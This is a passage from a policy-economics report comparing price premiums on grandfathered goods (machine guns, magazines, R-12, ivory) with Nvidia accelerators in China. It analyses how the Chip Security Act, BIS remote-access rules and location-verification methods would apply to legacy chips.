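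Wu and Olcott used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to trace at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips that reached China in the three months after the US tightened its controls in 2025. If spent entirely on B200 servers at the July price, $1 billion would have bought 16,000 to 19,000 chips. Although the controls had become stricter, the price of a B200 server fell by at least an eighth, from over 4 million yuan in mid-May to between 3 and 3.5 million in July, because more of the servers were reaching China.

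The low GPU rental prices of 2024 came from small firms willing to use smuggled chips. Alibaba and ByteDance avoided such chips, and their list prices were two to four times as high, though discounts narrowed the gap, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*.

China had also built too many data centres. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. Renting out a server for anything above its running cost is better for its owner than leaving it idle, so rents can fall a long way even if the owner paid extra for the chips.

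Lawful alternatives also helped. The A800 was nearly as good as the A100 and remained on sale for a year after the first rule, much like the rifles without flash hiders in 1994. The H20 was a poorer substitute for training and sold badly at first. Reuters reported that the price of an H20 server fell from about 1.4 million yuan in February 2024 to 1.1–1.3 million in May, below the 1.3–1.5 million that distributors charged for servers with Huawei's Ascend 910B.

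The A100 dates from 2020, and by late 2025 smugglers were bringing two later generations of chips into China. These newer chips and the glut of capacity probably explain most of the fall in the A100's price. Machine guns did not lose value this way because buyers could not get better ones.

### Why prices rose in 2026

US authorities began a crackdown on smuggling at the end of 2025. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia servers to Chinese buyers. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations. Sources told Reuters in April that prices had been climbing since early in the year but rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure.

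Demand was growing at the same time. Chinese models' share of the world's token usage (tokens are the units of text that a model processes) rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026, according to Morgan Stanley. Expensive memory chips also raised the cost of servers everywhere, but the price of a B300 server rose 75% in China between late 2025 and April and only 10% in the US, so most of the Chinese increase had local causes.

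Uncertainty about the H200 pushed buyers towards the B300, as the two governments had both approved H200 exports but could not agree on the conditions. Chinese chips were not an adequate substitute, because Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR was in short supply and its software lagged well behind CUDA, the Nvidia software on which most AI developers rely. The H200's price roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, even though 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong. Holders on the mainland evidently did not expect Beijing to admit those chips soon.

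An owner could rent out a server while its resale value rose. In April, a B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month. At that rate, a buyer who paid 4 million yuan in late 2025 would recover the cost in 21 months, before electricity. The server's resale value had also risen by about 3 million yuan in roughly half a year. Caijing interviewed an investor whose group had built a data centre in Guizhou with hundreds of Nvidia machines and let all of it to a large internet company. She most regretted not buying more machines while they were cheap.

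By December, the same calculation made buying look much worse. Freedom Bunker calculates that the price of one B300 server in China would pay for about six years of continuous rental at US rates, which is probably longer than the chip's useful life. Paying 22 million yuan makes sense only if the buyer expects Chinese rents well above American ones, expects to resell at a high price, or has no other way to get the computing power. If none of these is true, the quoted price is too high to last.

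Chinese firms had been able to rent Nvidia chips lawfully in Southeast Asian data centres without importing them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the November 16 rule limits chip sales to foreign data centres if they plan to give Chinese companies access to the chips. Soon afterwards, Nvidia told its partners to stop server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

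The rule split the market. B300 rents in China rose nearly 10% in the second half of November, according to one reseller. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the hourly rent per chip in the US fell about 7%, from $7.72 in October to $7.19, and that Asian data centres were trying to sell their spare capacity to American customers. Purchase prices in China rose mostly before the rule. Dealers were already asking more than 20 million yuan for Blackwell servers at the end of October, so the rule can explain little of the rise to 22 million unless dealers had anticipated it.

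### Chinese objections to tracking and shutdown functions

On July 31, 2025, two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator noted that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to include tracking functions, as the proposed Chip Security Act would require. It also said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

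Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips have no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could exploit them.

Bloomberg reported on August 12 that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work. In some of the notices, the authorities asked firms why they needed it when domestic chips were available, which suggests that they also wanted to protect the domestic chip industry. World Journal's *Nvidia AI晶片在中國黑市價格翻倍 B300飆到800萬人民幣 需求仍強勁* says that Beijing tightened its checks on H20 and H200 imports to speed the adoption of chips from Huawei and other local makers. A government with that motive would raise security concerns whether or not it believed them, so the official objections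 are weak evidence of how much a private buyer would pay to avoid tracking.

Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia chips when they could. The three internet firms' $35 billion order for graphics cards came more than a year after the summons. If buyers strongly feared a hidden shutdown function, they should also have hesitated to pay several million yuan for a smuggled B300, which Nvidia also makes and which runs its firmware. They may have feared it a little but needed the computing power more. These prices don't reflect buyers who refused Nvidia chips altogether, who may well include state bodies.

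Smugglers try to avoid tracking. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, and two resellers in China said they regularly checked diverted servers for them. These trackers were separate devices meant to catch smugglers, and a dealer who finds one can throw it away. The checks are a good sign that dealers fear arrest, but neither the resellers nor their customers named a price for a server without a tracker.

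These price reports can't show whether a governance feature such as location verification changes a chip's price, because nobody was selling otherwise identical chips with and without one. H20s cost less than H100s because they compute more slowly, and B300s cost more in Shenzhen than in Texas because US law restricts where Nvidia may send them.

Export controls restrict chips by destination, whereas a governance requirement would restrict them by production date or feature. A Chinese buyer who finds a smuggled B300 too expensive can't legally buy a new one at the US price. Under a governance requirement, a buyer in a permitted country could choose between a legacy accelerator and a new chip of equal or better performance that reports its location. He would pay extra for the old one only up to the value he places on avoiding that report. The Chinese premium of 2026 reflects the value of getting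 the computing power at all, which is much larger.

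## What made some prices keep rising and others fall back

Of the goods in the six cases, only registered machine guns have stayed far above their pre-ban price for decades. The table covers eight goods because one case, the 1994 law, affected three goods in different ways. Prices are adjusted for inflation, except for R-12 and the A100. The last column shows the time from the start of the ban until the price had lost at least half of its rise.

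| Good | Stock-to-use ratio | Leakage | Closest substitute | Loss of value with age | Transfer rule | Peak relative to pre-ban price | Half the rise gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault rifles | Over 16 years' output (all assault weapons) | Little | Same rifle without some fittings | Slow | Free resale | 1.3 times | 2 years |
| Handgun magazines | Unknown | Imports of all types, 19% of stock by 2000 | Ten-round magazine | Slow | Free resale | 2.3 times | Not by 1998 |
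| Rifle magazines | Unknown | Same imports, plus military surplus | Ten-round magazine | Slow | Free resale | 1.7 times | 1 year |
| Machine guns (M16) | At least 25 years' sales | Almost none | Semi-automatic rifle | Slow, with upkeep | Federal approval, $200 tax | Over 20 times | Not by 2025 |
| R-12 | 1–3 years' use | 14–28% of yearly demand | Converted system, or no cooling | None in storage | Sale to certified mechanics | 2–2.5 times the 1995 price | Months |
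| Raw ivory, China | Unknown | Very large (poaching) | Mammoth ivory | Very slow | Domestic sale legal until 2017 | 4 times | 26 years |
| Trucks with 2006 engines | Unknown | Glider kits, 6% of normal sales by 2015 | New truck, $7,000–10,000 dearer | Fast | Free resale | Unknown | Unknown |
| A100 chips, China | Unknown | Very large (smuggling) | A800, then newer smuggled chips | Fast | Owners resell within China | 2 times | 3 years or less |

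Five of the eight stock-to-use ratios are unknown, and the other three measure different things. The R-12 ratio divides the stock reported by Shapiro & Associates, 31 to 69 million pounds, by Mahoney's figure for yearly demand, 27 million pounds. Machine guns aren't used up as a refrigerant is, so their ratio compares the stock with yearly sales. The trade writer Dan Shea counts 177,000 transferable guns, and The Firearm Blog's *Why are Machine Guns so darned expensive?* (2016) gives 182,619. At most 7,000 changed hands through taxed transfers in 1990.

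### What holders earned

The next table shows what a holder gained or lost after inflation. It leaves out storage costs, commissions and any income from using the good. A safe bond paying 3% a year after inflation is a reasonable comparison.

| Good | Bought and sold | Total change | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handgun magazines | 1993–1995 | +127% | +51% |
| Handgun magazines | 1995–1998 | −21% | −8% |
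| Rifle magazines | 1994–1998 | −36% | −10% |
| Assault rifles | 1995–1999 | −23% | −6% |
| M16 | 1992–2017 | +550% | +8% |
| M16 | 2017–2025 | +17% | +2% |
| R-12, after inventory tax | June 1994–summer 1995 | −14% | −14% |
| R-12, after inventory tax | Summer 1995–1996 peak | About +110% | – |
| Raw ivory, China | 1989–2002 | −63% | −7% |
| Raw ivory, China | 2002–2014 | +1,000% | +22% |
| Raw ivory, China | 2014–2017 | −63% | −28% |
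| A100 chip, China | June 2023–late 2025 | −84% | −53% |

A dealer who bought handgun magazines at the 1995 price needed a 9% gain by 1998 to match the bond. Instead he lost 21%, which left him with 28% less than the bond would have paid, before storage costs. A dealer who bought in 1994, the year of the ban, did better, because the price rose 22% by 1998, or 5% a year. But shops charged up to 15% more than distributors, and someone who paid the full 15% markup and sold at the distributors' price would have earned only about 1.5% a year.

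Costs also reduce the M16's return. The buyer in 1992 owed a $200 transfer tax on top of the $2,100 price. The 2017 auction price of $24,150 is exactly $21,000 plus 15%, so the auction house probably charged the buyer a 15% commission, and the seller received at most $21,000. Together, the tax and commission lower the return from 8% to just under 7% a year, still more than twice the bond's. Upkeep reduces it a little further. Fortune (2018) reports that these guns fall apart without regular maintenance, and that one dealer counts on buying from owners who are tired of doing it.

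Holding R-12 was profitable only with good timing. A dealer who bought at $9 a pound in June 1994 and sold at the same price a year later lost the $1 a pound he paid in inventory tax. One who bought in the summer of 1995 and sold at the 1996 peak doubled his money, but the peak was brief and he could not have known when it would come.

The A100 figures compare asking prices for a chip with later prices for a server, so the loss is approximate. They also leave out rental income, which may have covered much of the loss. The table omits exempt trucks because nobody has compared their resale prices with those of later trucks.

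### The size of the stock

Among these three goods, prices held their gains longer when the stock was larger relative to annual supply, production or sales. R-12 had one to three years of supply, and its price fell back within months. Assault weapons had more than 16 years of production, and rifle prices fell back within two years. Machine guns had at least 25 years of sales, and their prices kept rising. Three goods can't prove much, but this is the reverse of what we would expect if a small stock were enough to keep a price rising.

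One problem is that the ratio depends on who uses the good. Shapiro and Associates expected Canadian car air conditioners to run short of R-12 as early as mid-1998, but expected household appliances to have enough until 2020 because they hardly leak. Another problem is that a high price brings units out of storage. Ianamico points out that owners had no good reason to sell an M16 when it was worth $500, but many are tempted at today's prices.

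News about the stock moved prices, as happened with R-22, a home air-conditioning refrigerant. The EPA allowed 55 million pounds of new R-22 in 2012 and was expected to keep cutting, but it raised the figure to 62.8 million in 2013. A Honeywell manager told ACHR News that the extra allocation had pushed supply well above demand and lowered prices. Mild weather and the use of other refrigerants in old equipment also reduced sales.

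By 2015 the shortage looked certain. ACHR News quoted a DuPont manager who put that year's production at 22 million pounds and demand at more than 55 million. Another supplier was in no hurry to sell at the current price and thought an increase was inevitable, though he couldn't say when. If demand had stayed at 55 million pounds a year, stored and reclaimed gas would have had to supply about 110 million pounds over the next three years. Prices fell in 2018 anyway, so the trade had badly misjudged the stock, the demand or both.

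### Leakage

Machine guns and magazines make a good comparison for leakage because both last for decades, and federal law stopped new production for civilians while letting owners sell existing ones. But a magazine was exempt if it had no serial number, whereas an exempt machine gun is on a federal register. Machine gun buyers pay mainly for that registration, or as Rock Island Auction Company puts it, "that little tax stamp is king". Importers had brought in 4.8 million old magazines by 2000, but no machine guns that private buyers could own.

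The timing weakens this explanation, though. Handgun magazines had lost a fifth of their 1995 value by 1998, before most of the imports arrived. If leakage caused the fall, the prospect of imports must have mattered more than the imports themselves. The two goods also differ in that the magazine ban had an end date and there were more than a hundred magazines for every transferable machine gun.

Nvidia's B300 is a cleaner test because the product and the ban stayed the same while the smuggling changed. In late 2025, a B300 server cost about 13% more in China than in the United States. By April 2026, after the crackdown on smuggling had begun, it cost nearly twice the US price. By September, it cost 10.3 to 15 million yuan, about three to four times the US price. Demand in China was also rising, so the crackdown may not explain the whole increase.

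Even heavy smuggling leaves black-market prices above prices abroad, because smugglers charge for the risk they take. The Minnesota Daily reported that CFCs sold for less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico and would fetch $13 to $20 on the American black market. Tax accounted for only about $6 of that difference.

### Substitutes

The best evidence that a close substitute holds a price down is the contrast between the prices of assault rifles and large handgun magazines. Buyers could replace the rifles with nearly identical new ones, but they couldn't do that with the magazines. Military surplus is a likelier reason than substitutes for rifle magazine prices falling back so much faster than handgun magazine prices, because both kinds of magazine had the same lawful replacement.

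For trucks, the extra cost of a cleaner engine caps the premium at about $10,000 unless buyers fear breakdowns. The ceiling for R-12 is harder to find. In the summer of 1995, The Spokesman-Review reported that a recharge cost up to $80 and a conversion $800, which is nearly twice the average conversion cost used in the R-12 section. At $800, converting a car that needed two more refills would have saved money only if R-12 cost at least about $134 a pound, and it then retailed for around $20. Yet one repair shop had already lost about 10% of its summer business because drivers chose to put up with the heat. Going without cost less than converting, so it must have limited the price at a much lower level than conversion would have.

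### Changes in demand

Chinese ivory prices fell 63% between 1989 and 2002 and 63% between 2014 and 2017. In the first period, carvers lost their foreign customers but could still sell within China. In the second, demand for luxuries weakened and ivory owners learned that they would soon be unable to sell legally within China either, although prices had begun to fall before that news.

In the years in between, the price rose elevenfold under the same international ban, most likely because Chinese demand grew, so a ban that lowers a price at first won't necessarily keep it low.

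Ianamico observes that First World War machine guns have risen less in price than more modern ones, although the same law and register cover both. He also credits Lage Manufacturing with much of the price rise for the MAC-10 and similar guns. Lage sells new upper sections that slow the rate of fire and make the guns easier to handle, and one version lets them fire rifle ammunition. Most grandfathered goods compete with substitutes that keep improving, but in this case better accessories made the old good more useful.

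In these comparisons, the availability of substitutes is the best guide to how large a premium can become, and leakage is the best guide to whether it lasts. Demand explains some of the largest price changes, but a buyer in 1986 or 1989 could hardly have predicted the internet or the growth of Chinese incomes. The size of the stock affected prices mostly when people had misjudged it.

### Why old units stay in use

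A premium gives owners a reason to keep old units working, so the exempt stock shrinks more slowly than its age would suggest. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, reviews the evidence on rules that treat units differently depending on when they entered service. In his basic model, owners keep old machines longer when new ones are more expensive, which is the Gruenspecht effect already described for trucks.

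Most of the studies he reviews found this delay. Nelson and colleagues' study of electric utilities estimated that the age of power plants increased by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. Another found that exemptions in the organic chemicals industry kept otherwise unprofitable plants open. Owners may also run exempt units harder. New coal plants had to operate expensive equipment to remove sulphur dioxide, so utilities cut output from those plants and ran older ones at full capacity in off-peak periods.

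The effect on pollution is less uniform. Gruenspecht estimated that the 1981 US car standards reduced new car sales by 2% to 5% over the first five years. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, because people kept older cars, but by 1990 they were 4.5% lower. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start.

Stavins expects the delay in replacing old units to be worst for goods with long natural lives, such as power plants and buildings. He says rapid technical progress makes the delay more harmful, because each old unit keeps a much cleaner one out of service. But rapid progress can also give owners a reason to replace old units sooner. Stavins leaves this out of his basic model, in which all machines are alike apart from wear. The A100 had lost more than four-fifths of its Chinese price by late 2025, as two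 newer generations of chips came in.

### What six cases can't show

Writers tend to cover bans that made something expensive more than cases like R-502, a supermarket refrigerant that was in surplus after its ban, or the truck standards that set off no buying rush. A random sample of grandfathered goods would therefore probably include more flat prices than this one. The date a price series ends also affects whether the price seems to have kept rising. R-22's price looked likely to keep rising in 2015 but had fallen back by 2018. The series for handgun magazines stops in 1998, just before most of the imports arrived, so it doesn't show their effect on prices.

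Owners can also influence the exemptions they get. Stavins argues that existing owners can organise against a rule, while future buyers usually can't, and he cites California drivers who defeated a requirement to retrofit their cars in the 1960s. Goods with many determined owners may therefore get the most generous exemptions, including the right to resell, and a lawful premium can be measured only where resale is allowed.

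Sellers supply much of the price data, especially for machine guns. Curtis Earl printed his graph of rising prices under the heading "MACHINEGUNS…YOUR BEST INVESTMENT", and the dealer in Fortune looks up a gun's price history to show buyers what return to expect. Rock Island, which auctions these guns, thinks their value is unlikely to go down. Shea expects them to "defy market price laws", though a fixed supply and growing demand raise prices in any market. The $21,675 M16 on GunBroker in May 2026 had 13 bidders, so a few more or fewer could have changed the price noticeably.

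Taxes and other rules also changed alongside the bans. In 1994, the Los Angeles Times reported that Freon had gone from less than $1 a pound to $20 or more, while the wholesale price was $8 to $10. Production was still legal, but US output of CFCs had fallen 62% since the Montreal Protocol, and the tax was $4.35 a pound. The twentyfold rise from the 1980s price to $20 came before the ban began, so it should not be credited to the ban.

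Machine guns have the opposite problem, because their tax stayed at $200 while prices rose. In 1984 the tax added 40% to the cost of a $500 M16, and Ianamico recalls people refusing to pay a $200 tax on a $100 gun. By 2017 the tax added less than 1% to the cost of an M16. The full cost of an M16, including the tax at both dates, rose about 15-fold after inflation, compared with 20-fold for the gun alone.

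## Which accelerators would escape a governance requirement

The Chip Security Act is the US bill closest to making a governance feature compulsory. Under its June 2026 wording, the requirement applies when someone ships a chip abroad or transfers it to a new user there, regardless of when the chip was made. An accelerator already in a foreign data centre would be exempt while it stayed with the same user, but would lose the exemption if it were sold to a new one. Few legacy accelerators could therefore be lawfully sold at a scarcity premium.

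### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, soon after prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate had included a version in its draft of the annual defence bill. On December 4, Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard that the last committee chairman whose consent negotiators needed had agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill, with changes her sources described as minimal. Negotiators had not published the final text, and Congress had not passed it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

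The June version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga 2026), which the bill's lead House sponsor wrote for the defence bill. The amendment would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip that someone exports, re-exports between foreign countries, or transfers within one. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether the chip has gone illegally to China or another country of concern, and must rely on techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law, which favours methods that work on chips already on sale.

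*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March version, which had the same three triggers. That version required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the June version ties the duty to what the department recommends to Congress. The triggers will probably be in the final law, since they stayed the same from March to June and Eastland's sources reported little change afterwards.

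If the president signs the bill in late December 2026, the department's recommendations will be due in July 2027, its draft rule in September and its final rule by the end of that year. Under the June version, the department would also review whether to require stronger mechanisms, starting within two years of enactment. After a review, it would have up to two years to impose them on chips exported or transferred from then on. An accelerator could therefore meet the 2027 requirement and still lack a feature the department requires in 2030.

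### Chips that stay where they are

The table shows how the June version would treat different accelerators once the final rule is in force.

| Accelerator | Mechanism required? |
|---|---|
| New chip, shipped abroad | Yes |
| Old chip in the United States, shipped abroad | Yes |
| Old chip abroad, same user and same use | No |
| Old chip abroad, sold to a new user in the same country | Yes |
| Old chip abroad, shipped to another foreign country | Yes |
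| Any chip that stays in the United States | No |

A sale within one country counts as a transfer because the June version uses definitions from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, a change of end user or end use is a transfer even if the chip never leaves its rack. The exemption therefore works like the one for homes in Berkeley, which ends when the home is sold. It may be valuable to the current owner, but he can't pass it on to a buyer.

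An owner of exempt chips could profit from the exemption without selling them, by renting out their computing power to customers who dislike location checks. Any premium would then appear mostly in rents rather than in second-hand prices.

Chips in the United States escape the requirement regardless of their age. An American buyer who doesn't want his chips located can buy new ones, so he has no reason to pay extra for old ones. But the clause states only that the Act does not direct the department to regulate chips in the United States. It does not forbid the department to do so under some other power.

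The June version also leaves out chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so a gaming graphics card would escape the requirement even if it left the factory after the final rule.

A law could instead exempt every accelerator made before a set date and let the exemption pass to each new owner. That would create a tradable stock, like the ammunition magazines grandfathered under the 1994 US ban. Exempt accelerators are most likely to sell at a premium in this case.

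### Rules that apply to existing chips

The Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 applies to installed chips of any age, because it depends on who uses their computing power. A foreign data centre needs a licence if it provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre that bought its chips in 2023 would therefore need a licence to provide more than that amount to Chinese companies in 2027.

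WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, even if the chip doesn't move or change owner. Whoever holds the hardware must comply with the rule, even if somebody else imported it.

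Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Counting from November 19, the deadline is February 17, 2027. After that, old and new chips have the same status, so nobody has a reason under the rule to pay more for an old one.

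The rule may not survive in full. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that the export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, and that BIS had backed a bill to extend its powers. Congress has not enacted that bill, so it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule.

BIS had been more lenient six months earlier. In guidance of May 31, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters, but it did not require bona fide data centre operators to stop using chips they already had. According to Hogan Lovells (2026), the exemption applies even to chips that may have arrived without a valid licence. It covers use, storage, servicing and disposal until further notice. Because the government can end the exemption at any time, it should add little to the price a buyer will pay for these chips.

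Nvidia can also reach old chips through its dealings with customers. On November 30 it announced that it would require some overseas neoclouds, firms that specialise in renting out AI computing, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software shows which chips a customer has and where they are, and Nvidia will also check sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Earlier that month Nvidia had made the software a condition for new cloud partners in South-East Asia, though it was unclear whether existing partners would have to adopt it (Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026)).

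Because this requirement applies to customers rather than shipments, it could cover accelerators that a neocloud installed years ago. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty. Nvidia could presumably withhold future supply and support, but that would matter less to a firm that buys used chips and wants nothing more from Nvidia.

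### What software can add to an old chip

Laws often exempt old trucks because retrofits are expensive. That cost matters less for accelerators if a software update is enough to meet the requirement. The number of accelerators a law has to exempt therefore depends on what the required feature needs from the chip.

The best-known location check times a reply. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the accelerator a message. The accelerator replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply took.

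Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond and have to go there and back, so a chip that replies after t milliseconds is at most 100 × t km away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km, which rules out mainland China, some 2,000 km away. A slow connection loosens this limit, so the check needs servers fairly close to the chips.

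The proof of identity depends on a secret key that the manufacturer has to build into the chip. The manufacturer can later send an update containing the code that uses the key, and anybody the regulator trusts can set up landmark servers later too. An accelerator with a built-in key can therefore gain a location check years after its sale. One without a key can run software that reports a location, but the report is less trustworthy because nothing in the hardware proves which chip sent it.

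Fleet Intelligence uses a program on the customer's servers that reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it works with three generations of chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but provides cryptographic proof of identity only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Yet Transformer reports that the timing method was successfully demonstrated on H100s, which are Hopper chips. If both accounts are right, the H100 has the necessary hardware, and Nvidia could probably extend the cryptographic proof to it. How many Hopper chips become legacy accelerators would then depend partly on whether Nvidia chooses to support them or a regulator requires it to.

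The table sorts features by whether they could be added to a unit already in use. The H800 and H20 are Hopper chips, and the A100 and A800 are from the generation before.

| Feature | What it needs | A100, A800 | H100, H200, H800, H20 | Blackwell, Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection or owner's declaration | Nothing in the chip | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fleet Intelligence reports | Software on the server | Not among supported generations | Yes | Yes |
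| Timed location check with proof of identity | Built-in key and software | Doubtful | Demonstrated on the H100 | Probably |
| Licence check before operation | Firmware able to enforce it | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Any feature that needs new circuits | A redesigned chip | No | No | No |

The June version of the Act accepts inspections as a security mechanism, along with regular declarations by a US-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for. Even an unmodified A100 could comply if the Commerce Department allowed its owner to use one of these options. The June version also doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. Almost any data-centre accelerator could meet a requirement that accepts inspections or declarations, so the ones that escaped it would mostly belong to owners who had no duty to comply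 or had refused to.

More existing chips would be unable to comply with a stricter law. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the Act, plans a bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced processors, each of which would have to verify its licence before connecting (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)). Nvidia says its chips have no remote shut-off, and it is unclear whether new firmware could stop existing ones from running. A usage meter that the owner can't reset would need protected memory in the hardware, which no update can add to a chip that lacks it.

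### Why an owner might refuse an update

Owners whose chips are where they aren't allowed have a reason to refuse a location check, but lawful owners may have reasons too. Fleet Intelligence sends data to Nvidia's cloud, which an operator with secretive customers may not want. Some countries restrict the transfer of data abroad, and the June version would require the Commerce Department to take such laws into account. Chinese regulators have objected to tracking functions in Nvidia chips, so firms they regulate may be unable to accept such functions.

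The Act would reveal where chips are but would not let anyone switch them off. Foster's licensing bill would go further, and some owners who expect it to pass might also prefer not to install the software that a later restriction could depend on.

If a chip stays exempt after it is sold, refusing the update can also be profitable. Suppose unaltered H100s sell for $2,000 more than updated ones. An operator with 10,000 of them would give up $20 million by installing the update, unless it could be removed before the sale. Even an owner who doesn't object to location checks would then have a reason to wait.

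The manufacturer can discourage owners from delaying the location check by putting it in the same update as security fixes or support for new AI software. An owner who refuses the update keeps his exemption, but his chip gradually becomes less useful. Old rifles and magazines didn't need updates from their makers to stay useful.

### Whether location checks are feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical side with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was that of course they could do it. He added that they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account, according to Infobae. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone isn't strong evidence.

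Nvidia's products are better evidence. In December 2025 the company confirmed to Reuters that its Fleet Intelligence software could tell which country a chip was in, but didn't say whether this would work against smuggling. It says the software now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. After the November announcement, it would be hard to argue that chips cannot report their location at all.

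Assessments from outside the industry are more optimistic. Transformer reports that the technology behind timed location checks already has commercial uses. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that signal-based checks were also the cheapest of the options in the Act. MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest to evade.

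Part of the disagreement is about what counts as feasible. Fleet Intelligence has worked for customers who agreed to install it, and 100,000 chips is only a sixth of the number of H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong this autumn. Nobody has published results from a compulsory system that includes unwilling owners. In such a system, the regulator would learn most from chips that don't report. The June version would let the Commerce Department require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. But a chip can also stop reporting because its server is broken, and without published failure rates it is hard to tell how many false alarms inspectors would have to follow up.

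### How a registry would change resale

A registry records who is responsible for a chip, which a location check does not show. The June version would let the Commerce Department keep a record of covered chips, with the location and current end user of each. The department could verify the ownership and location of any chip that someone "has" exported, wording that may include chips exported before the Act. It could demand information for the record only from people involved in exporting or transferring chips.

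Some of this information is already being collected elsewhere. Under the November rule, suppliers can ship to US-headquartered companies in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries without a licence if they file monthly reports. The National Law Review's summary of the required details includes the end users, product, quantity and date but no serial numbers, so the reports would be more useful for tracking shipments than individual chips. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will require its data centres to disclose the chips they import.

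If a registry listed only new chips, a chip missing from it could be either an old, exempt chip or a new one that somebody had diverted. A careful buyer would want proof of age, such as a serial number that Nvidia could match to a shipping date. Chips with such proof would sell for more than otherwise identical chips without it.

The government could instead register every legacy accelerator by a deadline and then close the list, as it did with machine guns in 1986. Unlisted chips would lose their exemption, which would make it much harder to pass off a newer chip as an old one. But registration would also take away much of the privacy that buyers of legacy accelerators want. The owner of a registered M16 accepts that the government knows about it, since he couldn't lawfully own the gun otherwise. A chip buyer who pays extra to keep his location private would have to report his name and address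 to get the exemption. He would still avoid continuous checks, which may be worth something to him, but probably less than complete privacy.

Requiring approval for each sale would lower the price further, because accelerators lose value quickly. Machine gun transfers could take six months in 2018, but that delay hardly matters for a gun that gains value every year. The price of an A100 in China fell by about 53% a year between mid-2023 and late 2025. At that rate, a chip would lose nearly a third of its value during a six-month wait.

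## What the cases predict for accelerators without governance features

If a law exempted existing accelerators and let the exemption pass to each new owner, most buyers would probably pay little extra for an exempt one. Storing chips in the hope of a premium would usually lose money, because chips lose value quickly and earn nothing in a warehouse. The main exceptions are buyers who can't lawfully get new chips, and years like 2026, when demand for computing power exceeded supply and some older chips became more expensive to rent.

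### The installed stock

The best estimates of the stock count chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does twice as many operations a second as an H100 counts as two. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running by then if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. *Largest AI Data Center* gives a worldwide total of 20.2 million on March 31, 2026.

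The stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If the stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, it will rise from 20 million in late 2025 to 125 million by the end of 2027, when the final rule under the Chip Security Act would be due.

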